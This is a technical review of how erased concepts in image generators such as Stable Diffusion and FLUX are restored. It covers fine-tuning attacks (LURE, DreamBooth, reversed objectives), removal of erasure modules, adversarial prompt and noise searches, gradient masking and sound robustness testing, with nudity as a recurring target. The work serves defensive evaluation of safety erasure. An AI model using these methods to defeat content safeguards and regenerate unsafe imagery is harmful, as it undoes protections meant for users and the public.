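Robust erasure methods keep the model's weights fixed while they search for attacks during training. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning change those weights, producing a model on which that search was never run.

A user may fine-tune an erased model on harmless pictures and accidentally bring the concept back. An attacker may fine-tune it on the target concept or, without any training, remove the part that does the erasing.

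### Taking the protection out

AdvUnlearn, S-GRACE and Receler leave the original denoiser unchanged, so an attacker can recover the original Stable Diffusion by restoring its text encoder or, for Receler, deleting the added modules. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls erasure by external modules "fragile in open-source settings".

For Stable Diffusion 1.4 this hardly matters, because anyone can download the original model. It would matter to a company that released only the erased version of a new model. Receler would still fail, because the release would contain the original denoiser. AdvUnlearn would fail if the model used a standard public encoder, but would be harder to defeat if the company had trained its own encoder and kept the original private.

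RACE, RECE and STEREO rewrite weights inside the denoiser, so they add no separate part that an attacker could remove. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) names two kinds of attack on weights, fine-tuning and using the pre-erasure weights. If the pre-erasure weights are private, an attacker's main option against these three methods is fine-tuning.

### Harmless pictures

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that fine-tuning on harmless pictures can undo erasure, an effect they call concept resurgence. They applied seven erasers to Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen subjects of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. None of the seven erasers uses an inner attack. The table shows the percentage of the time that models treated with five of these erasers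 produced the erased content, before and after fine-tuning.

| Eraser | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Unsafe content | Iron Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 | 0 → 10.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 | 0 → 36.7 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 | 0 → 10.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 | 10.0 → 26.7 |
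| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 | 0 → 0 |

Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the erasure of celebrities and objects by ESD and EraseDiff. ESD's results may be worse than usual, because its resurgence rose sharply with the number of concepts erased at once, a pattern the other six erasers did not show. Resurgence can also take very little training. After MACE erased ten celebrities, it appeared within 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 pictures.

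UCE barely changed after fine-tuning, though its unsafe-content figure means little because UCE had hardly erased that content to begin with. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because its formula maps the concept's name directly onto something more general, such as "a person". RECE uses the same formula on the same matrices and might be stable too, but they did not test RECE. Still, on at least one object task, UCE, ESD, MACE and SDD (another eraser that fine-tunes the model) sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car instead of an aeroplane.

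### What the linear analysis explains

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues replace the denoiser with a single matrix $W$, whose error on a noisy picture $x_t$ is $Wx_t - \epsilon$. The erased concept occupies a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, and $P_\mathcal{C}$ is the projection onto it. Perfect erasure means $P_\mathcal{C}W = 0$. The gradients from the fine-tuning pictures span another subspace, $\mathcal{S}$. They prove that the part of the gradient that falls in the erased subspace satisfies

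$$\lVert P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W L_t\rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_\mathcal{S}P_\mathcal{C}P_\mathcal{S})$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much the two subspaces overlap. A second bound covers the change in the weights themselves:

$$\lVert P_\mathcal{C}\Delta W\rVert_F \ge \frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda + (1-\alpha_t)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures along any erased direction. The less the pictures vary in those directions, the further the weights can move for a given gradient. The paper concludes from these bounds that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the subspaces overlap.

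The model supports a weaker conclusion. Differentiating its loss directly, with $P_\mathcal{C}W = 0$, gives

$$P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W L_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;P_\mathcal{C}$$

This expression does not depend on the pictures, so the erased weights start to move whatever the user trains on. They need not move back towards the concept, however. If the fine-tuning pictures contain nothing along some erased direction, the best denoiser removes everything along it as noise, which would suppress the concept further. The analysis therefore explains why fine-tuning moves the erased weights, but not why the concept returns. Its developers also say that it may not extend to nonlinear models, which include every real image generator.

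### The one robust eraser in the revival study

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, ran a similar test that included Receler. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on ten other subjects in turn, ordered by how close they were in meaning to the erased concept. For golf balls, the subjects included golf clubs, tennis balls and piano keyboards. The researchers trained on 50 pictures of each subject, made with a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3. To keep the erased concept out of these pictures, they used negative prompts, which specify what a generator should leave out, and screened the results with a classifier.

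The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the erased concept, before and after all ten rounds. A dash means that no result was reported for that combination.

| Erased concept | Original model | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98 | 0 → 54 | 1 → 11 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 4 |
| Dog | 100 | 18 → 100 | 0 → 5 | 28 → 49 | 0 → 22 |
| Van Gogh | 98 | 8 → 44 | 31 → 53 | – | 0 → 13 |
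| Nudity | 95 | 24 → 73 | – | 16 → 70 | 0 → 61 |

Receler did much better than ESD on golf balls, dogs and Van Gogh, but it lost most of its protection on nudity. After only four rounds, 53% of its pictures showed nudity. *The Illusion of Unlearning* still marks Receler as robust for nudity, because it counts a concept as revived only if the model reaches 30% on the classifier and also comes within 0.02 of the original model's CLIP score for matching the prompt. Receler's CLIP score was 0.28, below the 0.30 threshold. A model that draws nudity but follows the rest of the prompt poorly can therefore be rated robust. For someone worried about nudity, the 61% is the relevant figure.

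The cause of the 61% is less clear. Subjects close in meaning to nudity may show a lot of bare skin, so the screened training pictures could still have taught the model part of the concept.

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) repeated the ten-round test on two concepts and also found Receler the most stable eraser. With Receler, Van Gogh never came back, and golf balls appeared in at most 20% of pictures. Results for other erasers depended heavily on which erased copy was tested. This study's UCE copy still drew golf balls 80% of the time before any fine-tuning, compared with 1% in the earlier study.

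These results make Receler the best-tested robust eraser under harmless fine-tuning. They help a user who keeps its modules in place and wants to avoid restoring the erased concept by accident. They don't help a developer worried about attackers, because attackers can delete the modules.

Neither study tested AdvUnlearn, RACE, STEREO or S-GRACE, and ESD's failures don't reliably predict how they would do. STEREO trains the denoiser, as ESD does, but steers it away from several learned embeddings, which could make the change either harder or easier to undo. AdvUnlearn might survive harmless fine-tuning fairly well if the user trains only the denoiser, because AdvUnlearn's changes are in the encoder. Running the ten-round test on these four erasers, with ESD for comparison, would require few resources and answer much of the question of whether their erasure survives fine-tuning.

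### Fine-tuning on the concept itself

An attacker doesn't need to wait for an accident. Liu and Zhang tried two deliberate attacks on ESD and UCE, neither of which has an inner attack. One is DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures, which they ran for 500 steps. The other turns the ESD objective around and takes about 200 steps. It trains the model's prediction for the concept $c$ towards

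$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)]$$

where $c^*$ is a broader concept, such as a building when the target is a church, and $\gamma$ here sets the strength of the push.

Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 0.48% of ESD's pictures before the attacks, 76.68% after the reversed objective and 46.98% after DreamBooth. The rate for the original model was 74.88%. For UCE, the rates in the same order were 11.24%, 48.80% and 58.25%. In timed runs on one object, each attack took under seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

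The concept clearly became available again, but some of it may have come from the attack. With UCE, DreamBooth raised the rate for chain saws from 0% to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.25%. Recovering an old ability cannot explain the excess over the original model, so the reference pictures probably supplied it. For the reversed objective, the paper's notation is unclear about whether the predictions in the target come from the erased model or the original. If they come from the original, the attack copies the concept from a model that still has it.

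*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main result on deliberately fine-tuning a robust eraser. It attacks UCE, RECE and SPEED, of which only RECE has an inner attack. LURE's attack uses three pictures per concept and 1,000 training steps. Its loss combines the ordinary denoising error on those pictures with a term that keeps the model's predictions for different concepts at right angles, so that several erased concepts can return at once.

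RECE erased four kinds of object together, and the model generated none of them before the attack. After the attack, a classifier recognised English springer spaniels in 79.8% of pictures, parachutes in 81.4%, golf balls in 85.8% and French horns in 99.0%. The average was 86.5%, compared with 97.0% for UCE and 96.7% for the original model. RECE's inner attack may have made recovery slightly harder, but it did not come close to preventing it.

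However, those rates overstate the effect of fine-tuning alone. During generation, LURE checks the latent with a separate classifier and accepts an image only if the classifier rates the target concept as the most likely one. On UCE, removing this check lowered the rate for parachutes from 95.8% to 78.2% and for tench from 69.6% to 36.2%. The check may also explain why the rate for cassette players, which had not been erased, rose from 66.4% to 89.0% on RECE, above the original model's 70.6%.

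Some of the recovered pictures were also poor. When Sun and colleagues erased springers, tench and parachutes together, the restored RECE model had an FID of 178 for parachutes, compared with 33 for the restored UCE model (lower is better). A classifier can recognise a parachute in a picture that looks little like a normal photograph of one.

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, extended deliberate restoration to FLUX, a newer generator with a different architecture. They tested six erasers, none of which trains against an inner attack. The attacker has the original model $\phi$ generate 40 pictures of the concept, adds noise to them, and trains the erased model to predict

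$$\epsilon_\phi(z_t, t) + \eta\,[\epsilon_\phi(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\phi(z_t, t)]$$

with $\eta = 3$, so that it learns an exaggerated version of the original's response to the concept. (For FLUX, the same formula applies to that model's own kind of prediction.) Average success for nudity rose from 8.60% to 40.29% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 7.60% to 50.47% on FLUX. The update took about 2.4 minutes on the first and 5 minutes on the second.

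An attacker who has the original model could use it directly, so this method is useful mainly as a diagnostic. But it cannot show whether the erased model recovered a concept it still retained or learned it again from the teacher, because the teacher can generate the concept throughout.

In a more informative side experiment, Tae and colleagues kept the same teacher and prompt but replaced the pictures of the concept with unrelated ones. Success on models erased with ESD fell from 32.98% to 10.53% on Stable Diffusion and from 38.25% to 2.81% on FLUX, where it was no higher than before the attack. The drop suggests that erasure did more than disconnect a word from intact knowledge, since if it had only done that, training on almost any picture might be expected to reconnect them. Another possible explanation is that the teacher's signal is weak on pictures that look nothing like the concept.

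### Recovering a concept or learning it afresh

Fine-tuning can teach a model new concepts, so a successful attack shows residual knowledge only if the erased model learns faster than a model that never had the concept. A simple test would be to fine-tune both models on the same pictures and count the steps until each drew the concept in, say, half of its outputs. If the erased model took 200 steps and the other took 1,000, the erased model would have kept enough knowledge to save 800 steps of training. If both took 1,000, the concept would be effectively gone, even though fine-tuning could still teach it to the model again.

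None of the three studies of deliberate restoration made this comparison. DreamBooth teaches entirely new subjects from a handful of pictures in a few hundred steps, so restoring a concept with similarly little training does not by itself show that the model retained knowledge of it. LURE's three pictures are also less of a constraint than they sound, because with four pictures in each training batch and four concepts to restore, training would use each picture more than 300 times.

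The studies of harmless fine-tuning give better evidence here, although they made no such comparison either. Fine-tuning on pictures of other celebrities raised ESD's recognition rate for the erased ones from 14.4% to 95.0%. Those pictures cannot teach a model what the erased celebrities look like, so the faces must have been in the weights already. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on only the remaining examples.

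Among robust erasers, this kind of evidence covers only Receler, whose denoiser is unchanged and so still contains the concept. LURE shows that RECE's erasure can be reversed in practice, but not how much of the concept remained in the model after RECE.

### Defences that expect fine-tuning

Some defenders accept that people will fine-tune erased models and try to prepare for it. Aladawi and colleagues add a hardening stage after ordinary erasure. They choose things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and record the denoiser's activations while it draws them. In each layer they find the main directions in which those activations vary and build a projection $P$ onto them. Then they train the erased model for another 100 steps, removing those directions from every update:

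$$\nabla \leftarrow \nabla - \nabla P$$

The whole procedure takes about six minutes. Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during its own training, takes about two hours. The table compares their effects on ESD-u in the ten-round test. Each cell gives the round in which the concept revived and the highest rate the classifier recorded.

| Erased concept | ESD-u alone | With the projection | With Meta-Unlearning |
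|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Round 6, 71.4% | No revival, 28.6% | Round 7, 35.2% |
| Golf ball | Round 1, 75.0% | Round 4, 40.0% | No revival, 22.5% |

Each defence prevented revival for one concept and only delayed it for the other. The projection narrowly prevented revival for Van Gogh, at 28.6%, just under the 30% that counts as revival. The projection made no difference under any setting for golf balls erased with ESD-x. Concepts erased with Receler did not revive even without a defence, and the peak rate for golf balls rose slightly, from 20% to 25%, when a defence was added.

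The projection does not guarantee that the erasure survives later fine-tuning, although Aladawi and colleagues say it does. It restricts only the developer's own 100 steps. Whoever fine-tunes the model afterwards uses ordinary gradients, which can move the weights in any direction. Any protection comes from where the developer's steps leave the weights, and only tests can show how long it lasts. The published tests cover two concepts on one generator, with fine-tuning only on other subjects. They do not include DreamBooth, LURE or any other training on the erased concept.

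*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) tests its eraser, TRUST, against an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the erased concept. After 30 steps on 349 real nude pictures, the share of unsafe outputs rose only from 0.276% to 0.375%. This result is not evidence for adversarial training, however, because *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), which compares many erasers, does not list TRUST among the adversarially trained ones.

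Thirty steps is also a short training run. The reversed ESD objective used about 200 steps, DreamBooth 500 and LURE 1,000, and an attacker with a consumer graphics card can run any of them. A more useful test would keep training until the concept came back, then report the number of steps alongside the number needed by a model that had never learned the concept. Equal numbers would be the best result erasure could achieve.

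## Whether low attack success reflects gradient masking or narrow coverage

A low attack success rate may mean that the eraser removed the concept, but it could also have three other causes. One is gradient masking, in which misleading gradients steer the attacker's search away from inputs that would have worked. Another is narrow coverage, in which working inputs lie outside the part of the attack space the eraser trained on, in a region the attack did not search. Or training may have damaged the model so much that it draws many things badly, including the target concept. Gradient masking calls for a better search when testing, narrow coverage for a wider inner attack, and a damaged model for gentler training.

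### Where gradient masking comes from

A white-box attack usually computes how a small change in the input would change the attacker's loss (the gradient), takes a step that lowers the loss, and repeats. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that this search can fail even when the defence is vulnerable. They examined nine defences for image classifiers from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were of little use to an attacker. Using better approximations of those gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

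"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways a defence's design can spoil its gradients. An operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, gives a wrong gradient or none. Randomness at test time makes any single gradient estimate unreliable. A long chain of network evaluations can make the gradient explode or shrink to almost nothing. Training can also produce masking without any of these, if the network learns gradients that point the wrong way.

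Most robust erasers add no rounding or randomness, but the sampler runs the denoiser dozens of times, and gradients can become unusable over such a long chain. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and concept inversion avoid this problem by computing their loss at individual time steps. That loss is a substitute for the attacker's real goal, which is a finished picture that shows the concept.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues concluded that adversarial training did not mask gradients in classifiers, and they could not refute the robustness its developers had reported. However, training against one kind of small change to an image gave only limited protection against other kinds. If erasers behave like classifiers, narrow coverage is initially the more likely explanation for low attack success.

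### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients. The table sets them beside the evidence on robust erasers.

| Warning sign | Evidence on robust erasers |
|---|---|
| An attack that takes one gradient step beats an attack that takes many | No published comparison |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Present in one test of AdvUnlearn; absent for RACE, RECE and STEREO |
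| An attack with no limit on its changes succeeds less than 100% of the time | Present for starting-noise attacks; uninformative for text attacks |
| Random sampling works where gradient attacks fail | Partly present for RECE |
| Loosening the attack's limit does not raise its success | Absent in the one relevant test, on RACE's inner attack |

The third sign does not carry over well from classifiers. Someone who can change a photograph without limit can replace a cat with a dog, so an unlimited attack on a classifier should always work. Unlimited control of the prompt gives no such guarantee, because a perfectly erased model would resist every prompt. The sign makes sense only for attacks that can supply the whole picture. TINA can do this, and it reached about 80% success for nudity on both AdvUnlearn and STEREO. Imperfect search probably explains most of its failures.

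The relevant evidence on random sampling comes from Lu and colleagues, whose noise probe recovered concepts from RECE almost twice as often as UnlearnDiffAtk did. But the probe kept the best of several images, and it varied the noise while UnlearnDiffAtk varied the words. In the same experiments, concept inversion succeeded 58.2% of the time on RECE, so gradient-based search worked well on this model once it was not limited to actual words.

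The only evidence on the fifth sign comes from the tests Kim and colleagues used to tune RACE's inner attack. When they doubled the limit on the attack's changes, its success for churches rose from 70% to 86%, and doubling the limit again raised it to 90%, as expected if the attack's gradients are useful. However, it is unclear whether they attacked models that had already gone through RACE's training. The same tests also seem to show that doubling the number of search steps cut success for golf balls from 82% to 56%, which would be strange. The golf-ball figures for the shorter search are identical to the church figures for the longer one, so the apparent drop may be a copying error.

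### SneakyPrompt's lead on AdvUnlearn

The clearest warning sign comes from Li and colleagues' nudity tests of AdvUnlearn, where the black-box attack SneakyPrompt succeeded on 28 of 50 prompts (56%) and the white-box attack UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 8 (16%). That gap is too large to be chance. A white-box attacker has the model's weights as well as everything a black-box attacker has, so UnlearnDiffAtk should have done at least as well as SneakyPrompt.

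If an attack that tries real prompts and checks the resulting images beats a gradient attack, the cause could be gradient masking or the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens. A gradient shows which way to move a vector by a small amount, but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. There may be no token where the gradient points, and the nearest one may make the prompt worse. An attack that tries real prompts avoids this problem, so it can beat a gradient attack even when the gradients are accurate.

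The RECORD results favour this second explanation. RECORD has the same loss as P4D but uses gradients only to shortlist replacement tokens, and it did far better than P4D against AdvUnlearn. If the gradients were useless, a shortlist based on them should be little better than a random one. Beerens and colleagues did not test random shortlists, a simple comparison that would help settle the question.

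UnlearnDiffAtk may also have been a weak attack in the tests by Li and colleagues. SneakyPrompt's success rate was 12 to 18 percentage points higher on UCE, Forget-Me-Not and SPM. None of these methods trains against an attack, so adversarial training can't have caused those gaps, although the gap on AdvUnlearn was much larger, at 40 points. The comparison also wasn't purely between query-based and gradient-based attacks, since Li and colleagues list SneakyPrompt among the attacks that use a surrogate model.

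This sign of gradient masking does not appear in the other robust erasers. In the same tests, SneakyPrompt never succeeded against RECE or STEREO, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on most prompts. Kim and colleagues found that the black-box attack PEZ succeeded against RACE 2% of the time, while both white-box attacks succeeded nearly 50% of the time.

### Gradients that do work

AdvUnlearn's gradients cannot be useless in general, because concept inversion relies on them and often succeeds. The attack adjusts its learned vector by differentiating through both AdvUnlearn's modified text encoder and the denoiser, and Xiang and colleagues found that it succeeded 76.76% of the time for nudity. Li and colleagues report only 8% against AdvUnlearn for textual inversion, the technique behind concept inversion. Their version of the attack was probably weak, because they also report only 16% against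 ESD, where two other groups found 75% and 86%.

Starting-noise attacks provide limited evidence against gradient masking. TINA uses an empty prompt and adjusts only the latent, so its gradients never pass back through the text encoder. Its success against AdvUnlearn is therefore consistent with an encoder that masks gradients completely. STEREO changes the denoiser, and TINA's success against it shows that gradients with respect to the latent are useful. Concept inversion mostly fails on STEREO, however, so gradients with respect to the text could still be misleading.

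Nobody seems to have tested AdvUnlearn or STEREO directly for gradient masking, whether by plotting attack success against a rising search budget, restarting the search from many random points, or mapping the loss around a failed attack. The closest work is *Dark Miner* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which presents an eraser that repeatedly learns an embedding likely to restore the concept, checks whether it works, and erases it. The loss fell in all four UnlearnDiffAtk runs that the paper plots, two successful and two unsuccessful.

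In the failed runs, the gradients lowered the loss but a lower loss did not produce the concept, which suggests a problem other than masking. Meng and colleagues point out that the attack measures how well the model removes noise from a picture that already shows the concept. When the model later generates from pure noise, it no longer has that picture to help. Four runs are too few to settle much, and a search can lower its loss slightly while remaining far from the best solution.

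Concept inversion shows a similar mismatch on artistic style. When Xiang and colleagues used it to recover Van Gogh's style, it mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh. The learned vector had captured something about the painter, but the style classifier was scoring brushwork. This may be why the attack succeeded only 8% of the time on ESD, which other attacks break easily.

### Separating poor search from narrow coverage

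Two comparisons can help separate these explanations. If a tester keeps the loss and input type fixed but uses a better search method, any extra success comes from inputs that the first search missed, as with RECORD's lead over P4D. If the tester keeps the loss but changes the input type, extra success suggests that the defence's coverage was too narrow.

Switching from UnlearnDiffAtk to concept inversion is a change of the second kind, and it more than triples the success rate on AdvUnlearn in tests by Xiang and colleagues. Narrow coverage may not explain the whole rise, because a continuous vector is also easier to optimise than a string of tokens. But the same switch lowers the success rate on STEREO. STEREO's training against learned embeddings can explain that drop, while an easier search cannot. The *SuMa* comparison between erasing two learned embeddings and erasing three also supports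 coverage as an explanation.

A wider inner search can also help against attacks outside it. Komaei Koma and colleagues trained erasers on the starting noise most likely to bring the concept back, and compared each eraser with and without this change. Under Ring-A-Bell, which searches for prompts, the number of erasure failures in 200 pictures fell from 107 to 76 for the eraser EAP and from 92 to 80 for ESD, though the second drop could be chance. Everything else about each eraser stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the change much better than one between two different methods would.

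### General damage to the model

SalUn runs no attack during training, yet UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 13.38% of nudity prompts against it, compared with 23.24% for AdvUnlearn. One possible reason is that SalUn damages the model more. When Meng and colleagues used SalUn to erase nudity, the FID for ordinary captions rose from 21.1 to 42.2 (higher is worse). When they used it to erase a crayon style, the FID reached 221. Three of the four attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time on the crayon model, but a model with an FID that high can hardly draw anything well.

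Gradient ascent shows the same pattern. It doesn't train against any attack, but in experiments by Lu and colleagues, concept inversion had a 0.6% success rate against it, compared with 6.3% against STEREO. After erasure with either method, the model drew unrelated concepts recognisably only about half the time.

Changing the settings of a single eraser gives more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues added a penalty to RACE that kept its weights closer to the original model's. The FID improved slightly, from 25.16 to 24.42, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity rose from 47% to 62%. When Meng and colleagues removed one of the terms in their eraser that protect the model's other abilities, the share of nude pictures under ordinary prompts fell from 12.07% to 8.24%, but pictures matched captions unrelated to nudity less well. Li and colleagues, who developed AEGIS, also describe a trade-off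 in existing methods between stronger erasure and image quality.

Damage to the model does not fully explain low attack success. AdvUnlearn's FID is close to ESD's, yet UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against AdvUnlearn about a third as often as against ESD. *Dark Miner* reports an FID of 21.7 for its own eraser, almost the same as the original model's, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it on 18% of prompts, compared with 37% for SalUn. Concept inversion makes AdvUnlearn draw nudity most of the time, so the model has not lost the ability to do so.

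CLIP scores, which measure how well the attack pictures match their prompts, suggest the same conclusion. In tests by Li and colleagues, pictures generated under UnlearnDiffAtk scored 12.53 for AdvUnlearn and 27.55 for ESD. Under SneakyPrompt, the scores were almost the same, at 22.90 and 23.09. AdvUnlearn's low score under UnlearnDiffAtk is therefore probably due to the prompts that the attack found, which may have lost most of their original meaning, rather than to the model losing its ability to follow text.

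Damage to the model is harder to rule out for STEREO because its attack success rates are low for both prompt attacks and concept inversion. An FID computed over thousands of everyday captions could also miss damage that affects only images of people. Developers who erase nudity should therefore check how well the model draws people in swimwear or ordinary clothes. If it draws them about as well as before erasure, general damage is a poor explanation for a low attack success rate.

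### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Several well-known attacks are not enough to test an eraser if nobody chose them with that eraser in mind. An attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences for classifiers. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks of their own, but Tramèr's group used existing techniques to push the accuracy of every defence well below the published figure. A common mistake among the developers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

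Three of their cases have close parallels in concept erasure. One defence used a separate detector for each class of image. Its developers' attack tried to fool all the detectors together, although an attacker only has to fool one. A loss that targeted one detector at a time reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The UnlearnDiffAtk runs in which the loss fell but the attack still failed suggest that its loss is not consistent.

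Another defence, ME-Net, hid random parts of each image. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 35% to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 random masks. A version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves by itself, probably because the attack used during training was too weak. AdvUnlearn and RACE could have a similar weakness, since they estimate the loss for their training attacks from very few noise samples.

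In the third case, two attacks that should have performed about equally had success rates of 8.5% and more than 32%. This gap led Tramèr and colleagues to read the code, where they found that the developers' attack left out a standard step. The gap between P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk in the tests by Li and colleagues is worth investigating in the same way.

Papers on erasure still rely heavily on ready-made attacks. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) and *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) both run UnlearnDiffAtk with its developers' search length. On 95 nudity prompts, *UnHype* (2026) reports success rates of 0.00% for UnlearnDiffAtk and 1.05% for Ring-A-Bell, so the black-box attack again did better, but by only one image. The paper concludes that its eraser is strongly robust.

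UnHype uses a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. If those weights depend on the prompt, an adaptive attacker would look for prompts that lead the hypernetwork to produce weights that erase the concept poorly. UnlearnDiffAtk was not designed to do that. The near-zero success rates show that two existing attacks fail, but they are little evidence of how UnHype would hold up against an attacker who has read the paper.

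The published designs of other erasers also suggest where to attack. An attack on RACE could start its search outside the box of embeddings that RACE's training covered. An attack on S-GRACE could favour embeddings far from the concept's meaning, which the inner attack avoided during training. An attack on AdvUnlearn could rewrite the whole prompt, as RECORD does. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Xue and colleagues have since used language-model agents to attack erasers, and these agents do part of that analysis, so developers have less reason to skip it.

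### A sound test for an eraser

A good test begins with a claim that an experiment could refute. "Robust to adversarial prompts" is too vague to test. A developer could instead claim that an attacker who has the model's weights but controls only the text can produce the concept on at most 5% of a given set of prompts. That claim defines the attacker's access, the inputs they control and the result that would refute it.

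Before training, the developer should set aside at least one family of attacks and not use it to design or tune the eraser. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* lists some candidates, such as concept arithmetic, which combines the model's predictions for several prompts. None of the robust erasers discussed here trains against it. Someone other than the developer, ideally with no stake in the result, should then build an adaptive attack against the finished eraser. If the developer changes the eraser in response, the new version should be tested with a new adaptive attack, because the old one influenced its design.

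The tester should also keep increasing the search budget until attack success stops rising. When Tramèr and colleagues used more search steps and ten random restarts against one defence, accuracy fell by only another percentage point, which gave them some confidence that their attack was near its limit. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, yet UnlearnDiffAtk's standard search takes a few dozen.

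Each step takes longer on an image generator than on a small classifier. UnlearnDiffAtk takes about 26 minutes per prompt, so running it on 142 prompts takes roughly 62 hours on one graphics card, and ten restarts would take 26 days. A tester could shorten this by using fewer prompts or more cards. An attacker needs only one working prompt and can keep searching until one is found.

A flat curve from a single attack would still not rule out masking, because a search trapped by misleading gradients also stops improving. The tester also needs at least one search that does not depend on gradients and one, like RECORD, that checks the true loss. If all the attacks level off at a similar success rate, masking is much less likely.

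More attempts also give the detector more chances to be wrong. Suppose a nudity detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures. If a tester generates 20 pictures for each prompt and counts any flagged picture as a success, false alarms alone will produce a success on about $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$ of prompts, assuming independent errors. The tester should therefore run a negative control with the same number of attempts on a competent model that never learned the concept.

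Along with the attack results, the developer should report image quality, both for unrelated subjects and for close neighbours of the target concept. Otherwise a badly damaged model could appear the most robust. Testing the same eraser without its inner attack, as Komaei Koma and colleagues did for their change to the noise, also helps show how much of the protection comes from adversarial training.

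### The worst case on nudity

The highest success rate is the one that matters to a defender, because an attacker can pick whichever attack works best. The table covers the nudity tests by Xiang and colleagues. Each cell gives the highest success rate, in per cent, among the attacks included so far.

| Attacks included | ESD | RECE | SalUn | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt attacks | 76.05 | 66.20 | 15.49 | 23.24 | 25.35 |
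| Concept inversion added | 76.05 | 66.90 | 15.49 | 76.76 | 25.35 |
| TINA added | 82.39 | 80.28 | 71.13 | 78.87 | 80.99 |

With prompt attacks alone, AdvUnlearn and STEREO look about equally robust. Adding learned embeddings raises the attack success rate against AdvUnlearn to the level of ESD but leaves the rate against STEREO unchanged. Adding starting noise brings the rate above 70% for all five erasers. A developer who tested only prompt attacks would therefore judge AdvUnlearn very differently from one who also tested learned embeddings.

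Even these maximums understate what an attacker could do with all the attacks together. Let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on prompt $i$ and 0 if it fails. The table uses the left-hand side of

$$\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{i,a} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_a s_{i,a}$$

whereas an attacker who tries every attack on every prompt achieves the right-hand side. The two are equal only if one attack succeeds on every prompt that any of the others can break. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the best attack for each input for this reason.

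Several attacks combined could succeed on many more prompts than any one of them alone. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and concept inversion were tested against STEREO on the same 142 prompts and succeeded on 35, 36 and 24 of them. Their combined success rate would be 25.35% if their successes overlapped as much as possible, and 66.90% (95 of 142) if they didn't overlap at all. Against AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 33 prompts and concept inversion on 109, so together they could break all 142. The published totals don't show how much the successes overlap, but the researchers could work it out from their existing results.

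Meng and colleagues reported a combined result of this kind, taking the best of several attacks. Their own eraser failed 28.0% of the time, compared with 34.0% for SalUn and 76.0% for Concept Ablation. But in a separate test in the same paper, concept inversion alone succeeded against SalUn 47.6% of the time. The two tests used different prompts and example pictures for learning the embedding, so even a best-of-several figure depends on the prompts and pictures used.

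An attacker can also change several inputs at once. A prompt that fails with ordinary noise may work with carefully chosen noise, and testing each attack separately would miss this. Li and colleagues found that other attacks succeeded more often when combined with their starting-noise attack. The worst case also includes longer searches and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

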